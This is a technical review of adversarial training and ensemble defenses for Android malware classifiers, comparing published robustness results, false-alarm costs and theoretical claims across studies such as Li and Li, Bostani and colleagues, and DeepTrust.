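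The mixture's advantage can almost disappear against a still stronger search. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked two networks, one trained against rFGSM and the other, AT-MaxMA from 2023, trained against three PGD attacks. They used Android apps from Malscan, ran each gradient-based attack for 10,000 steps and adjusted its settings to each defense. Their own attack, σ-binary, tries to evade detection with as few changes as possible. With no limit on the number of changes, it evaded the rFGSM network 99.45% of the time and AT-MaxMA 96.62% of the time. The l2 version of PGD evaded AT-MaxMA slightly more often (91.75%) than the rFGSM network (89.21%). Both networks were harder to evade when the attacker could make only a few changes.

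Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also found that the rounding at the end of an attack can distort the comparison. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method that keeps the total change small, tends to move many features by small fractions, which ordinary rounding discards. They replaced ordinary rounding with a rule that ranks features by how far the search has moved them, then switches them one at a time until the detector calls the app benign. With the better of two older rounding rules, the attack evaded the rFGSM network, which was trained against a single attack, 26% of the time, and AT-MaxMA, which was trained against a mixture, 37% of the time. With the new rule, the rates rose to 68% and 65%. The older rule had made both networks look much safer than they were, and the rFGSM network look safer than AT-MaxMA.

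### Where the mixture does worse

The Androzoo results are less favorable to AT-MA:

| Attack | Undefended | AT-rFGSM | AT-Adam | AT-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.75 | 98.13 | 98.63 | 98.75 |
| BCA | 22.63 | 39.00 | 26.00 | 92.13 |
| PGD-l1 | 22.63 | 37.88 | 26.00 | 89.88 |
| PGD-l2 | 51.13 | 74.00 | 82.25 | 76.50 |
| PGD-l-infinity | 22.63 | 97.75 | 78.25 | 52.38 |
| Max mixture | 22.63 | 37.25 | 26.00 | 42.25 |
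| Iterated max mixture | 22.63 | 36.00 | 25.75 | 29.75 |

AT-MA again performs far better than AT-rFGSM against attacks that change one feature at a time. It doesn't share AT-rFGSM's weakness to l1 PGD, but it catches only 52.38% of the malware altered by l-infinity PGD, compared with 97.75% for AT-rFGSM. An attacker who can use either method gains almost as much from one weakness as from the other, so AT-MA is only five points better than AT-rFGSM against the max mixture and six points worse against the iterated version.

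Li and Li attribute this to training the network against four attacks at once, which leaves it less robust to each than one trained against a single attack. AT-MA is a small network, so limited capacity is a plausible explanation. That explanation would also fit their finding that an ensemble of five networks trained against the same mixture caught 92.13% of the malware that l-infinity PGD altered.

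Another possible explanation is that l1 PGD usually produced the highest loss, so the max strategy discarded most of the l-infinity examples. Li and Li do not report how often each attack produced the highest loss. Training a larger single network, or averaging the four losses, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The table also gives evidence that all four PGD attacks can miss the same evasive vectors. The undefended network caught 22.63% of the malware, or 181 apps, under l1 PGD, l-infinity PGD and both mixtures. These must be the same 181 apps, because the max mixture succeeds wherever any of its attacks does. Yet under a mimicry attack with just one benign guide, the network caught only one of the 800 apps. Evasive versions of at least 180 of the 181 apps therefore existed within the allowed changes, but the gradient-based searches found none of them, even over several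 rounds.

AT-MA has the same problem on a smaller scale. It caught 238 of the Androzoo apps under the iterated max mixture but only 183 under mimicry with 30 guides, so mimicry found evasive versions of at least 55 apps that the iterated mixture missed. Adding more gradient-based attacks to training might not find these versions.

### Malware that resembles benign apps

Mimicry and GDKDE, the gradient attack that pulls malware toward benign samples, both remain effective against AT-MA. The accuracies under attack are:

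| Attack | Drebin: AT-rFGSM | Drebin: AT-Adam | Drebin: AT-MA | Androzoo: AT-rFGSM | Androzoo: AT-Adam | Androzoo: AT-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDKDE | 66.75 | 78.13 | 70.13 | 10.38 | 2.63 | 30.63 |
| Mimicry x1 | 90.63 | 87.00 | 95.75 | 21.75 | 13.25 | 58.13 |
| Mimicry x30 | 62.13 | 60.75 | 80.38 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 22.88 |
| Iterated max with GDKDE | 4.50 | 14.88 | 63.13 | 3.13 | 0.25 | 19.13 |

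AT-MA usually does better than the other two networks here, although AT-Adam resists GDKDE better on Drebin. But an attacker who tries 30 benign guides can evade AT-MA with about one in five Drebin apps and more than three in four Androzoo apps.

Li and Li suggest that the altered malware has a feature distribution similar to that of benign apps, so no detector trained on these features could reliably separate the two. In the extreme case, a malicious app and a benign one have identical feature vectors, and the detector must give both the same label. They also suggest that malware in the Androzoo data is closer to benign apps than malware in Drebin is, even before it is altered, which would explain why mimicry works so much better on Androzoo.

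If this is right, the remedy is to find features that are harder to imitate, because no choice of training attacks can separate identical vectors. However, the experiment doesn't show that AT-MA had reached that limit, because neither mimicry nor GDKDE was in its training mixture. GDKDE uses gradients, so a defender could include it, and the network might then learn to recognize more of these apps.

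Attackers who can't see AT-MA's parameters do less well. Li and Li altered each app against their other five detectors, then tested the altered versions on AT-MA. It caught 92.25% of the GDKDE versions on Drebin and 77.35% on Androzoo. With the iterated max with GDKDE, it caught 94.23% and 85.55%, compared with 63.13% and 19.13% when the attacker worked on AT-MA directly. These figures count all altered versions together, so an attacker who could submit every version of an app and keep one that worked would succeed more often.

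### More false alarms

AT-MA also flags more harmless apps. The table gives the results without an attack, in percent:

| Network | Drebin: false positives | Drebin: false negatives | Drebin: F1 | Androzoo: false positives | Androzoo: false negatives | Androzoo: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.32 | 3.72 | 96.93 | 0.48 | 2.74 | 97.26 |
| AT-rFGSM | 2.45 | 2.74 | 90.23 | 0.66 | 2.05 | 97.11 |
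| AT-Adam | 1.45 | 3.27 | 93.22 | 0.96 | 1.61 | 96.51 |
| AT-MA | 3.66 | 1.59 | 87.18 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 93.60 |

Li and Li explain that training on altered malware makes the network classify a larger region of feature space as malicious. That region includes some unaltered malware that the ordinary network misses, but it also includes harmless apps. On their Drebin test set, which has about 8,500 benign apps and 1,100 malicious ones, AT-MA misses about 18 malicious apps, compared with 42 for the ordinary network, but raises about 310 false alarms, compared with 27.

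Training against a single attack also hurts performance on Drebin, though less. On Androzoo, AT-rFGSM has almost the same F1 as the undefended network, while AT-MA loses nearly four points. The Windows networks show the same tendency. Training against rFGSM raises the false positive rate from 8.2% to 11.8%, while training against BGA leaves it unchanged.

Whether the added false alarms on Drebin are acceptable depends on how often attackers alter their malware to evade the detector. An app store that reviews thousands of harmless apps for each malicious one would notice the false alarms long before the benefit.

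### Other choices in adversarial training

More recent work suggests that what adversarial training achieves depends on several choices besides the set of attacks. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors. They varied the type of classifier, the features, the attack used in training, the number of changes allowed and the share of training malware altered. They then tested the detectors against two attacks that leave the app working: PK-Greedy, which uses the detector's parameters, and EvadeDroid, which uses only its output.

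The results confirm that a detector trained against one realistic attack can fail badly against another. With Drebin features, a neural network trained against PK-Greedy scored 63.6% against that attack and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training against JSMA, which ignores many of the constraints on real apps, gave 59.3% and 48.4%, respectively.

These results depended on the choice of features. Bostani and colleagues also tested RAMDA, a set of 379 features, in place of the 10,000 Drebin features. With RAMDA, a network trained against EvadeDroid scored 84.8% against that attack and 86.0% against PK-Greedy. With Drebin features, the scores were 17.7% and zero. A smaller feature space leaves fewer combinations for training to miss, so changing the features may sometimes improve robustness more than adding an attack to training. But the smaller set also gives the detector less information. Without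 adversarial training, the neural network had an F1 of 82.8% with RAMDA and 88.9% with Drebin features.

The max strategy assumes that the example with the highest loss is the best one to train on. Bostani and colleagues compared training against PGD, whose examples have a high loss, with training against JSMA, whose examples have a lower one. Of 240 models trained against JSMA, 120 resisted the realistic attacks better than their PGD counterparts. This even split counts against the assumption that a higher loss reliably makes a better training example, but it doesn't show that low-loss examples are better in general.

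Allowing more changes in training did not reliably help either. For neural networks, robustness showed no consistent trend as the limit rose from 5 changes to 100. With Drebin features, limits from 100 to 800 brought little or no benefit and sometimes did harm. Li and Li had recommended training on the largest possible set of changes, but their attackers had no limit like the one in the newer tests, where attackers could change at most 100 features, so the two findings are compatible. A defender who expects attackers to change only a few features may gain nothing by training against thousands of changes.

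Altering a larger share of the training malware was more useful, because it often made neural networks more robust with little effect on their accuracy without an attack. A neural network using Drebin features kept its F1 at about 89% after training against PGD with up to 50 changes, which suggests that the large loss on Li and Li's Drebin data is avoidable. The two studies used different apps and limits, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. Linear classifiers fared worse, and one fell from 86.1% to 72.6% with a limit of 100 changes.

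Bostani and colleagues compared the features that different attacks alter to explain when training against one attack protects against another. Robustness tended to be higher when training often changed the same features as the later attack. This would explain AT-MA's success against BCA, JSMA and Grosse if l1 PGD alters similar features, but Li and Li did not measure the overlap. It also fits a negative result in *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), where gradient-based training did little to stop attacks on real programs. The paper's explanation is that gradients often lead to changes that an attacker can't make or has no reason to make.

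Training on realistic attacks avoids such changes but is slow. Bostani and colleagues needed between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds to produce an example with PGD or JSMA, and over 200 seconds with PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid. Computing the effects of possible program edits in advance cut this to about one second, but a single pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours. They trained each model against only one attack, and a max mixture of several realistic attacks would multiply the training time.

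## Adding an ensemble: the adversarial deep ensemble

AT-MA's weaker results on Androzoo may come from its limited capacity. An *ensemble* has more capacity and combines the outputs of several networks into one prediction, so an attacker has to mislead the combination. Li and Li trained two ensembles of five networks each against the max mixture. On Androzoo, both did far better than AT-MA against most of the strong attacks, but on Drebin they did clearly worse than AT-MA against the iterated max mixture.

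### Two methods with similar names

The name *ensemble adversarial training* originally referred to a way of training a single model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) addresses a weakness of training on fast attacks that take only one gradient step. A network trained this way can learn to mask its gradients instead of becoming robust. Its loss surface then curves sharply around each training input, so a single gradient step no longer points toward a harmful change, but other searches still find one.

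Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the training examples from other networks, which they had trained beforehand and left unchanged. The network being trained could not weaken those examples, because they didn't depend on its parameters. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network trained this way had a worst error of 27.0% under attacks transferred from models not used in its training, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training. But its error under a one-step white-box attack rose from 21.4% to 26.0%, so the method mainly protects against attackers who cannot see the model.

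*Adversarial training of an ensemble* is a different method, in which the defender attacks the combined model and trains all its members together. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, tested it on the CIFAR10 photographs with pairs of networks whose probabilities they averaged. These are the accuracies after 500 steps of PGD:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
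| Two networks, no adversarial training | 2% |
| One network, adversarially trained | 44% |
| One wider network with about as many parameters as two | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately and then averaged | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one model | 52% |

Neither widening the network nor averaging separately trained networks produced the last pair's extra five points, so they came from joint training. Li and Li applied this method to malware, using the max mixture as the training attack.

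Later papers use the term "ensemble adversarial training" in two senses. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) uses it for training a model against several attack methods, as AT-MA does, while *Learning from Peers* (2025) uses it for methods that train the members of an ensemble.

### How the ensemble works

Each of the five networks produces two *logits*, the raw scores for "benign" and "malicious" that the softmax function converts to probabilities. Li and Li take a weighted average of the logits and apply softmax once, at the end:

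F̄(x) = softmax(Σ wᵢZᵢ(x)), with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Here Zᵢ(x) is the pair of logits from network i and wᵢ is its weight. Li and Li chose logits because earlier work found that averaging them produced the most effective attacks on ensembles, and their training depends on effective attacks.

Averaging logits instead of probabilities can change the prediction. Suppose that three networks have equal weights, and that their "malicious" logits for a malicious app exceed their "benign" logits by 2, 2 and −5. The networks then give probabilities of 88%, 88% and 1% that the app is malicious. The average probability is 59%, so the ensemble would catch the app. The average logit difference is −1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 42%, so the ensemble would miss it. An attacker can therefore sometimes evade an ensemble that averages logits by pushing one network to an extreme score, even while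 the others still detect the malware.

The basic version, ADE-MA, uses AT-MA's training objective but replaces the single network with the ensemble, so the four PGD attacks target the combined prediction. Each gradient passes through five networks of AT-MA's size, so each attack step takes about five times as much computation.

Training also sets the weights. The defender holds the networks' parameters fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the same loss. The defender then *projects* the result, replacing it with the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, if a step leads to (0.7, 0.4, −0.1), the projection subtracts 0.05 from the first two weights and sets the third to zero, giving (0.65, 0.35, 0). A network that contributes nothing useful can therefore drop out of the prediction.

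An ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes, but ADE-MA's objective contains nothing that directly makes the members differ. Li and Li's second version, dADE-MA, adds a separate loss for each member:

J_ens = J + γ · Σ Jᵢ.

J is the objective of ADE-MA. For each of the first four members, Jᵢ is that member's own loss on malware altered by a PGD attack, with a different attack for each member. The fifth member trains on unaltered programs so that the ensemble also handles ordinary apps. The factor γ sets the weight of these separate losses. Li and Li chose its value by experiment, using 1 for Drebin and 0.1 for Androzoo.

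### What the theory allows

Li and Li support the design with a theorem that compares the ensemble with its members. They imagine an ideal network and define a member's error as the average squared difference between its logits and the ideal ones over a set of adversarial examples. If the members' errors are "non-negatively correlated," their Theorem 2 gives

error of the ensemble ≥ (error of the best member) / l,

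where l is the number of members. This is a lower bound. It allows an ensemble of five to have as little as a fifth of the best member's error, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The proof starts by expanding the square of the weighted average. Let ηᵢ be the difference between the ideal logit and that of member i, and let eᵢ be the average of ηᵢ². The ensemble's error is then

Σ wᵢ²eᵢ + Σ wᵢwⱼ · E[ηᵢηⱼ],

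where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different members. If these cross terms are not negative, dropping them can only lower the total. What remains is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/eᵢ, and its value is then 1 / Σ(1/eᵢ). That value can't be less than the smallest error divided by l.

If three members have errors of 1, 2 and 4, the reciprocals of those errors are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 7/4, so the best weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the cross terms are zero, the ensemble's error is 4/7, or about 0.57, which is lower than the best member's error of 1. The theorem's bound is 1/3, which the ensemble would reach only if all three members had an error of 1.

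Positive cross terms reduce the gain. The next table assumes that every pair of errors has the same correlation, so E[ηᵢηⱼ] is that correlation times √(eᵢeⱼ). The middle column keeps the weights at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the last column uses the best non-negative weights for each correlation.

| Correlation | Error with the original weights | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
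| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the original weights make the ensemble worse than its best member. The best weights with that correlation are about 0.82, 0.18 and 0, so the ensemble excludes its weakest member and is only 5% better than its strongest.

Li and Li conclude that the ensemble's error could be lower than that of any member, and that it could be arbitrarily large if the members can't resist the attack. Both conclusions are compatible with the theorem, but neither predicts how a particular ensemble will perform. The proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the product of two members' average errors, E[ηᵢ] · E[ηⱼ], is not negative, but the proof needs the average of the product, E[ηᵢηⱼ], not to be negative. The two quantities differ by the covariance of the errors, so the first can be positive while the second is negative.

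The theorem has two other limitations. It measures squared distance from an ideal logit, which is only loosely related to detection. If the ideal score is 5 and positive scores mean "malicious," a member that gives 12 catches the malware with a squared error of 49, while one that gives −1 misses it with a smaller squared error of 36. The theorem also compares the members and the ensemble on the same adversarial examples, but a white-box attacker computes new examples against whatever model the defender uses. Those may be much harder for the ensemble than examples computed against one member.

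*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a more encouraging result for ensembles that decide by majority vote. If the members fail independently, the probability of a majority failing drops exponentially as members are added, and a similar bound holds when their failures are weakly correlated. If an attack fools each of five independent members 20% of the time, it fools the majority about 6% of the time. But if it fools each member 60% of the time, it fools the majority 68% of the time, so voting is worse than using a single member. The result concerns an attack aimed at one model and then tried on others. An attacker who targets the ensemble itself looks for changes that fool several members together, so the members' failures are less likely to be independent.

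### Opposite results on two datasets

Li and Li tested the ensembles on the same 800 malicious apps from each collection that they used for AT-MA. The table gives accuracies under attack, in percent:

| Attack | Drebin: AT-MA | Drebin: ADE-MA | Drebin: dADE-MA | Androzoo: AT-MA | Androzoo: ADE-MA | Androzoo: dADE-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-l1 | 90.13 | 85.25 | 89.75 | 89.88 | 88.38 | 88.50 |
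| PGD-l-infinity | 72.38 | 81.75 | 84.50 | 52.38 | 92.13 | 88.13 |
| Max mixture | 71.13 | 71.00 | 79.63 | 42.25 | 83.88 | 82.75 |
| Iterated max mixture | 65.13 | 38.25 | 52.75 | 29.75 | 59.63 | 72.75 |
| Iterated max with GDKDE | 63.13 | 36.13 | 51.00 | 19.13 | 36.50 | 30.13 |
| GDKDE | 70.13 | 76.13 | 71.13 | 30.63 | 54.50 | 50.88 |
| Mimicry x30 | 80.38 | 83.00 | 77.75 | 22.88 | 48.88 | 46.25 |

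Both ensembles largely fix AT-MA's weakness to l-infinity PGD on Androzoo, and they lose less than two points against l1 PGD. As a result, they detect about twice as much malware as AT-MA under the max mixture. Under the iterated version, dADE-MA outperforms AT-MA by 43 points.

On Drebin, the ranking of the three defenses depends on how long the attacker searches. Under the plain max mixture, ADE-MA matches AT-MA's accuracy, and dADE-MA's is eight points higher. Repeating the mixture for up to five rounds finds evasive versions of another 262 of the 800 apps against ADE-MA and another 215 against dADE-MA, but only 48 more against AT-MA, which then has the highest accuracy.

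Li and Li found a similar pattern when they varied the number of steps in individual gradient attacks. ADE-MA tended to do better than AT-MA when the attacker took few steps and worse when the attacker took many. Under most attacks that change one feature at a time, dADE-MA did better than ADE-MA once the attacker took more than about 60 steps. Research on images gives further reason to distrust short tests of ensembles. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined an ensemble trained for diversity whose reported accuracy under attack was 48%. Taking more and larger steps lowered this to 10%, and adding repeated runs and a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

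The large gain on Androzoo also depends on the attack. When Li and Li added GDKDE to the iterated mixture, dADE-MA's accuracy there fell from 72.75% to 30.13%, and its advantage over AT-MA shrank from 43 points to 11. The training mixture did not include GDKDE. On Drebin, adding GDKDE made little difference to any of the three detectors.

Mimicry with 30 benign guides gives a less lopsided comparison, because it doesn't use gradients and so an irregular loss surface can't hinder it. On Drebin, ADE-MA is about three points better than AT-MA, and dADE-MA is about three points worse. On Androzoo, both ensembles catch about twice as much of this malware as AT-MA does, but more than half of it still evades them. All three detectors use the same 10,000 features, so identical vectors for malicious and benign apps can't fully explain AT-MA's poor result on Androzoo.

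Attackers who can't see the ensemble do much worse. When Li and Li ran the iterated max with GDKDE against the other five detectors, ADE-MA caught 97.33% of the altered Drebin apps and dADE-MA caught 96.93%, compared with 94.23% for AT-MA. On Androzoo, the figures were 93.93%, 97.15% and 85.55%, in the same order. The ensembles' advantage is more consistent when this attack targets another model, though the other five detectors were different for each detector tested, so each faced a slightly different set of altered apps.

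### The cost in false alarms

The ensembles don't restore the accuracy on ordinary apps that AT-MA lost. These are the results without an attack, in percent:

| Detector | Drebin: false positives | Drebin: false negatives | Drebin: F1 | Androzoo: false positives | Androzoo: false negatives | Androzoo: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-MA | 3.66 | 1.59 | 87.18 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 93.60 |
| ADE-MA | 4.96 | 1.59 | 83.61 | 4.32 | 1.45 | 88.28 |
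| dADE-MA | 3.69 | 1.95 | 86.94 | 3.65 | 1.57 | 89.77 |

The Androzoo test set contains about 18,300 benign apps. AT-MA wrongly flags about 390 of them, dADE-MA about 670 and ADE-MA about 790. The ensembles also miss slightly more unaltered malware than AT-MA. Li and Li suggest that the ensembles concentrate on altered examples that are outliers.

The extra false alarms make the Androzoo gains harder to interpret. A detector can catch more altered malware by flagging more apps of every kind, and a defender could make AT-MA do the same by lowering the probability at which it flags an app. Li and Li did not compare the detectors at equal false positive rates, so part of the ensembles' advantage may come from flagging more apps. The comparison is fairer on Drebin, where AT-MA and dADE-MA have almost the same false positive rate. There, dADE-MA is 12 points better than AT-MA against l-infinity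 PGD and 12 points worse against the iterated max mixture.

To see what dADE-MA relies on, Li and Li trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to imitate it on Drebin. They used the forest to narrow down the features, then measured how much dADE-MA depended on those that remained. Of the 20 most important features, 18 help it recognize benign apps. The iterated max with GDKDE often changes eight of the 20, including calls that check the phone's location or network status. Relying on signs of harmlessness leaves dADE-MA vulnerable to attackers who can add those signs to malware.

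The fifth most important feature is an advertising component that Li and Li consider neutral. They argue that adversarial training leads the ensemble to use features that are more robust but separate malware from benign apps less well, which would explain some of the lost accuracy on ordinary apps.

### Members that resemble one another

Li and Li also measured how similarly the members respond to attacked malware. They passed altered Drebin apps through each ensemble and computed the correlation between the "malicious" logits of every pair of members, which gives ten pairs for five networks. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the pairs:

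| Attack | ADE-MA | dADE-MA |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry x30 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Iterated max with GDKDE | 0.18 ± 0.22 | 0.39 ± 0.17 |

Li and Li used these figures to check the theorem's assumption and found that most of them supported it, with several exceptions in ADE-MA. The check is only partial because the assumption concerns the logits' averages, and correlation measures only how the logits vary together.

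dADE-MA's members are more alike than ADE-MA's, which is the more surprising result because Li and Li added the separate losses to make them differ. This may be because all four attacks train members to recognize that altered malware is still malicious, and members that learn this well give similar scores. Ten pairs from one dataset are too few to be sure, particularly since the pairs share members and so are not independent.

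Lower correlation also didn't consistently go with greater robustness. Under the iterated max attack with GDKDE, ADE-MA's members had a mean correlation of only 0.18, yet the ensemble caught 36% of the malware, compared with 51% for dADE-MA. Under mimicry, the ensemble with the less correlated members caught more, 83% compared with 78%.

The worked example helps explain how the more correlated ensemble can perform better. With the original weights, a correlation of 0.18 gives an error of about 0.75, and a correlation of 0.39 gives about 0.97. But if separate training also halved each member's error, the error at 0.39 would drop to about 0.48. An ensemble can also have low correlation and still fail completely. If an attack pushes every member's score to about −3 on every app, with small random differences, the correlation is close to zero and all the members are wrong.

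### Whether the members must already be robust

Li and Li conclude that an ensemble improves robustness when its members are "robust enough," and that its value is unpredictable when they are vulnerable. Other work supports the second point. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak defenses for image classifiers and found that an attacker who knew about them could defeat the combination with little more distortion than the strongest defense alone required. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), an ensemble of three models missed less unaltered malware than a single model but was no more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of neural networks, of decision trees, and of both on security data. Attacks that adjusted their mix of methods to the detector evaded all three more than half the time.

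The first half has weaker support, because Li and Li did not report each member's robustness. They inferred it from the curves, in which ADE-MA did better under short attacks, when its members were presumably still robust, and worse under long ones. The curves are consistent with their explanation, but also with an ensemble whose loss surface only slows the attacker down.

The difference between the datasets also fits this explanation poorly. If AT-MA's accuracy is a rough guide to how robust a network of this size can become, the ensemble members should have been stronger on Drebin than on Androzoo, and the benefit should have been larger on Drebin. Instead, both ensembles did worse than AT-MA on Drebin and much better than AT-MA on Androzoo. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the members may differ from AT-MA, but the published results don't explain the reversal.

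Grefenstette and colleagues provide a more direct counterexample from image classification. They jointly trained an ensemble of four networks, then attacked each network separately and the ensemble as a whole. The individual networks classified 34.4%, 43.9%, 38.7% and 23.7% of the attacked images correctly, while the ensemble classified 49.7% correctly. The networks were also less accurate than the ensemble on unaltered images, scoring between 49.0% and 79.1% compared with 87.6%. They suggest, but did not test, that each network is more confident on the images where it is robust and so has more influence on the ensemble's predictions for those images.

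Strengthening the members may still help. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proved that an ensemble can reduce classification errors on hard examples under certain conditions. They then improved existing image ensembles by distributing hard examples among the members and adding a training term aimed at the members' worst weaknesses. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) got its best results by training on examples that challenged both the whole ensemble and each member. The separate losses in dADE-MA have a similar purpose, and dADE-MA beat ADE-MA against the iterated max mixture on both Android datasets.

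Li and Li's experiments do not separate the effect of combining networks from that of having five times as many parameters. Comparing the ensemble with one larger network, and with five networks trained separately against the max mixture, would separate the two effects. Attacking each member alone would show whether the Androzoo ensembles had stronger members than the Drebin ones.

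## Later ensembles: cascades, changing models and adaptive attackers

Li and Li's ensembles average their members' outputs, which gives the attacker a single score to lower. Among later defenses, DeepTrust, an Android detector from 2025, instead consults its networks in a fixed order, and *moving target defenses* switch between models or replace them during use. Attackers have also adapted by tailoring their mix of methods to the detector.

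### Averaging, vetoes and random choice

Suppose that two networks, A and B, each estimate the probability that an app is malicious, and that the detector flags an app at 50% or more. An attacker has three altered versions of the same malware:

| Version | A | B | Average of A and B | Flag if either network does | Pick a network at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | Evades | Caught | Evades half the time |
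| 2 | 80% | 30% | Caught | Caught | Evades half the time |
| 3 | 40% | 45% | Evades | Evades | Always evades |

Version 1 gets past the average because A classifies it as benign with such high confidence, although B still detects it. *Veto voting*, which flags an app if any member does, catches it. But it also adds to the false alarms. If each network wrongly flags 1% of benign apps, the pair wrongly flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

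No rule in the table stops version 3, which fools both networks. Such versions are rarer when the networks fail on different inputs, but anyone testing the ensemble has to look for them. An attacker who targets only network A may find version 1 but never version 3, which would make veto voting look safer than it is.

### DeepTrust's cascade

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, built a cascade from two networks with the same layers but different training. Let s be the score from the more heavily trained network and w the score from the other. A third score, a, comes from an isolation forest, an anomaly detector fitted to the second network's internal representations of benign apps. The cascade works as follows:

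1. If s ≥ 0.78, return s.
2. Otherwise, if w ≥ 0.5 or a ≥ 0.5, return w.
3. Otherwise, return s.

The app counts as malicious if the returned score is at least 0.5. In effect, the cascade flags an app if s ≥ 0.78, if w ≥ 0.5, or if s ≥ 0.5 and a < 0.5. This is close to veto voting, except that a high value of a clears an app that only the first network scores as suspicious, and only moderately so. That exception makes sense if a high value of a means that the app resembles benign ones, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

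They argue that the cascade hinders attackers who search step by step, because the attacker can't tell which network produced a score. For example, if s is 0.80 and w is 0.95, the cascade returns 0.80. If a change to the malware then lowers s to 0.77, the cascade moves on to the second network and returns 0.95. The change has brought the malware closer to evading detection, but the returned score has gone up, so a search guided by that score may discard the change.

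This does protect against an attacker who sees only the returned score. But it resembles gradient masking, because the evasive version may still exist even though the score doesn't guide the attacker to it. The jump would not mislead an attacker who could estimate both networks' scores separately.

Both networks learn from a single training attack rather than a mixture. The method adapts "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch of apps several times. Each time, it updates the network and revises the changes to the apps, choosing the features with the largest gradients. It makes fewer passes through the data to compensate, so the network receives no more updates than in ordinary training. The first network trains on each batch ten times, with up to 100 changed features, and the second trains on each batch twice, with up to 75.

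The first network also trains on softened labels:

y′ = (1 − λ)y + λf(x), with λ = 0.5.

Here y is the true label and f(x) is a random forest's estimated probability of malware. If the forest gives a malicious app a probability of 0.6, the network trains toward 0.8 instead of 1. This is meant to keep the network from becoming overconfident and to make its representation differ from the second network's.

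### The 2025 competition

DeepTrust won the feature-space track of a contest at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organized the contest, called the *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, which had three tracks: attacks on feature vectors, attacks on real apps, and the natural change of apps over time. The competition's page lists only the 2025 round.

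Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The first two tracks tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and required a false positive rate of at most 1%. In the feature-space track, the attacker knew the Drebin features and could query the detector without limit, seeing its score each time. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the most successful sets of changes. It started from features of benign apps and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features.

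The table gives the false positive rate and the share of malware caught, in percent. The last two rows, which were not competition entries, show DeepTrust's networks working alone.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.32 | 43.28 | 33.84 | 19.92 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.36 | 14.96 | 10.64 | 5.44 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.28 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
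| First network alone | 1.70 | 80.16 | 47.04 | 26.56 | 12.40 |
| Second network alone | 0.44 | 75.52 | 17.04 | 9.60 | 4.32 |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say DeepTrust outperforms the next-best competitor by up to 266%. That competitor is SecSVM, a linear classifier that spreads its weights evenly so that its result doesn't depend on only a few features. DeepTrust caught 249 of the 1,250 attacked malicious apps (19.92%), while SecSVM caught 68 (5.44%). The improvement is large, but about four out of five attacked apps still evaded DeepTrust.

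Much of the gain came from the first network, which caught more than twice as much malware as SecSVM at 100 changes but had too high a false positive rate for the competition. Adding the other parts brought that rate below 1%. It also raised detection at 50 and 100 changes, but lowered it slightly at 25.

DeepTrust did much better when the attack edited actual APK files. It was not an official entrant in that track, but on the same test it caught 77.68% of the altered malware, only eight fewer apps than without an attack. The next-best detector caught 35.84%. The attacker knew nothing about the model or its features and could use only edits that had already produced a valid APK. In the track on change over time, DeepTrust came a close second to the original Drebin detector.

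### Does a more different partner help?

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's success to the difference between its networks' internal representations. To test this, they paired an undefended network with each of several others, in either a simplified cascade or an average. As a rough measure of difference, they used the correlation between each network's logits and those of the undefended one. Networks trained only on softened labels had correlations of 0.97 and 0.93, so their outputs were nearly the same as the undefended network's. Adversarial training produced larger differences:

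| Detector | Correlation with undefended network | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1 | 0.38 | 75.44 | 15.28 | 5.20 |
| Trained with 75 changes | 0.82 | 1.06 | 81.36 | 31.36 | 10.00 |
| The same, in a cascade | | 1.66 | 84.96 | 40.08 | 10.56 |
| The same, averaged | | 0.52 | 79.60 | 21.28 | 5.76 |
| Trained with 100 changes | 0.87 | 1.56 | 84.24 | 37.68 | 9.60 |
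| The same, in a cascade | | 1.20 | 82.24 | 37.12 | 10.40 |
| The same, averaged | | 0.42 | 77.52 | 21.68 | 6.72 |

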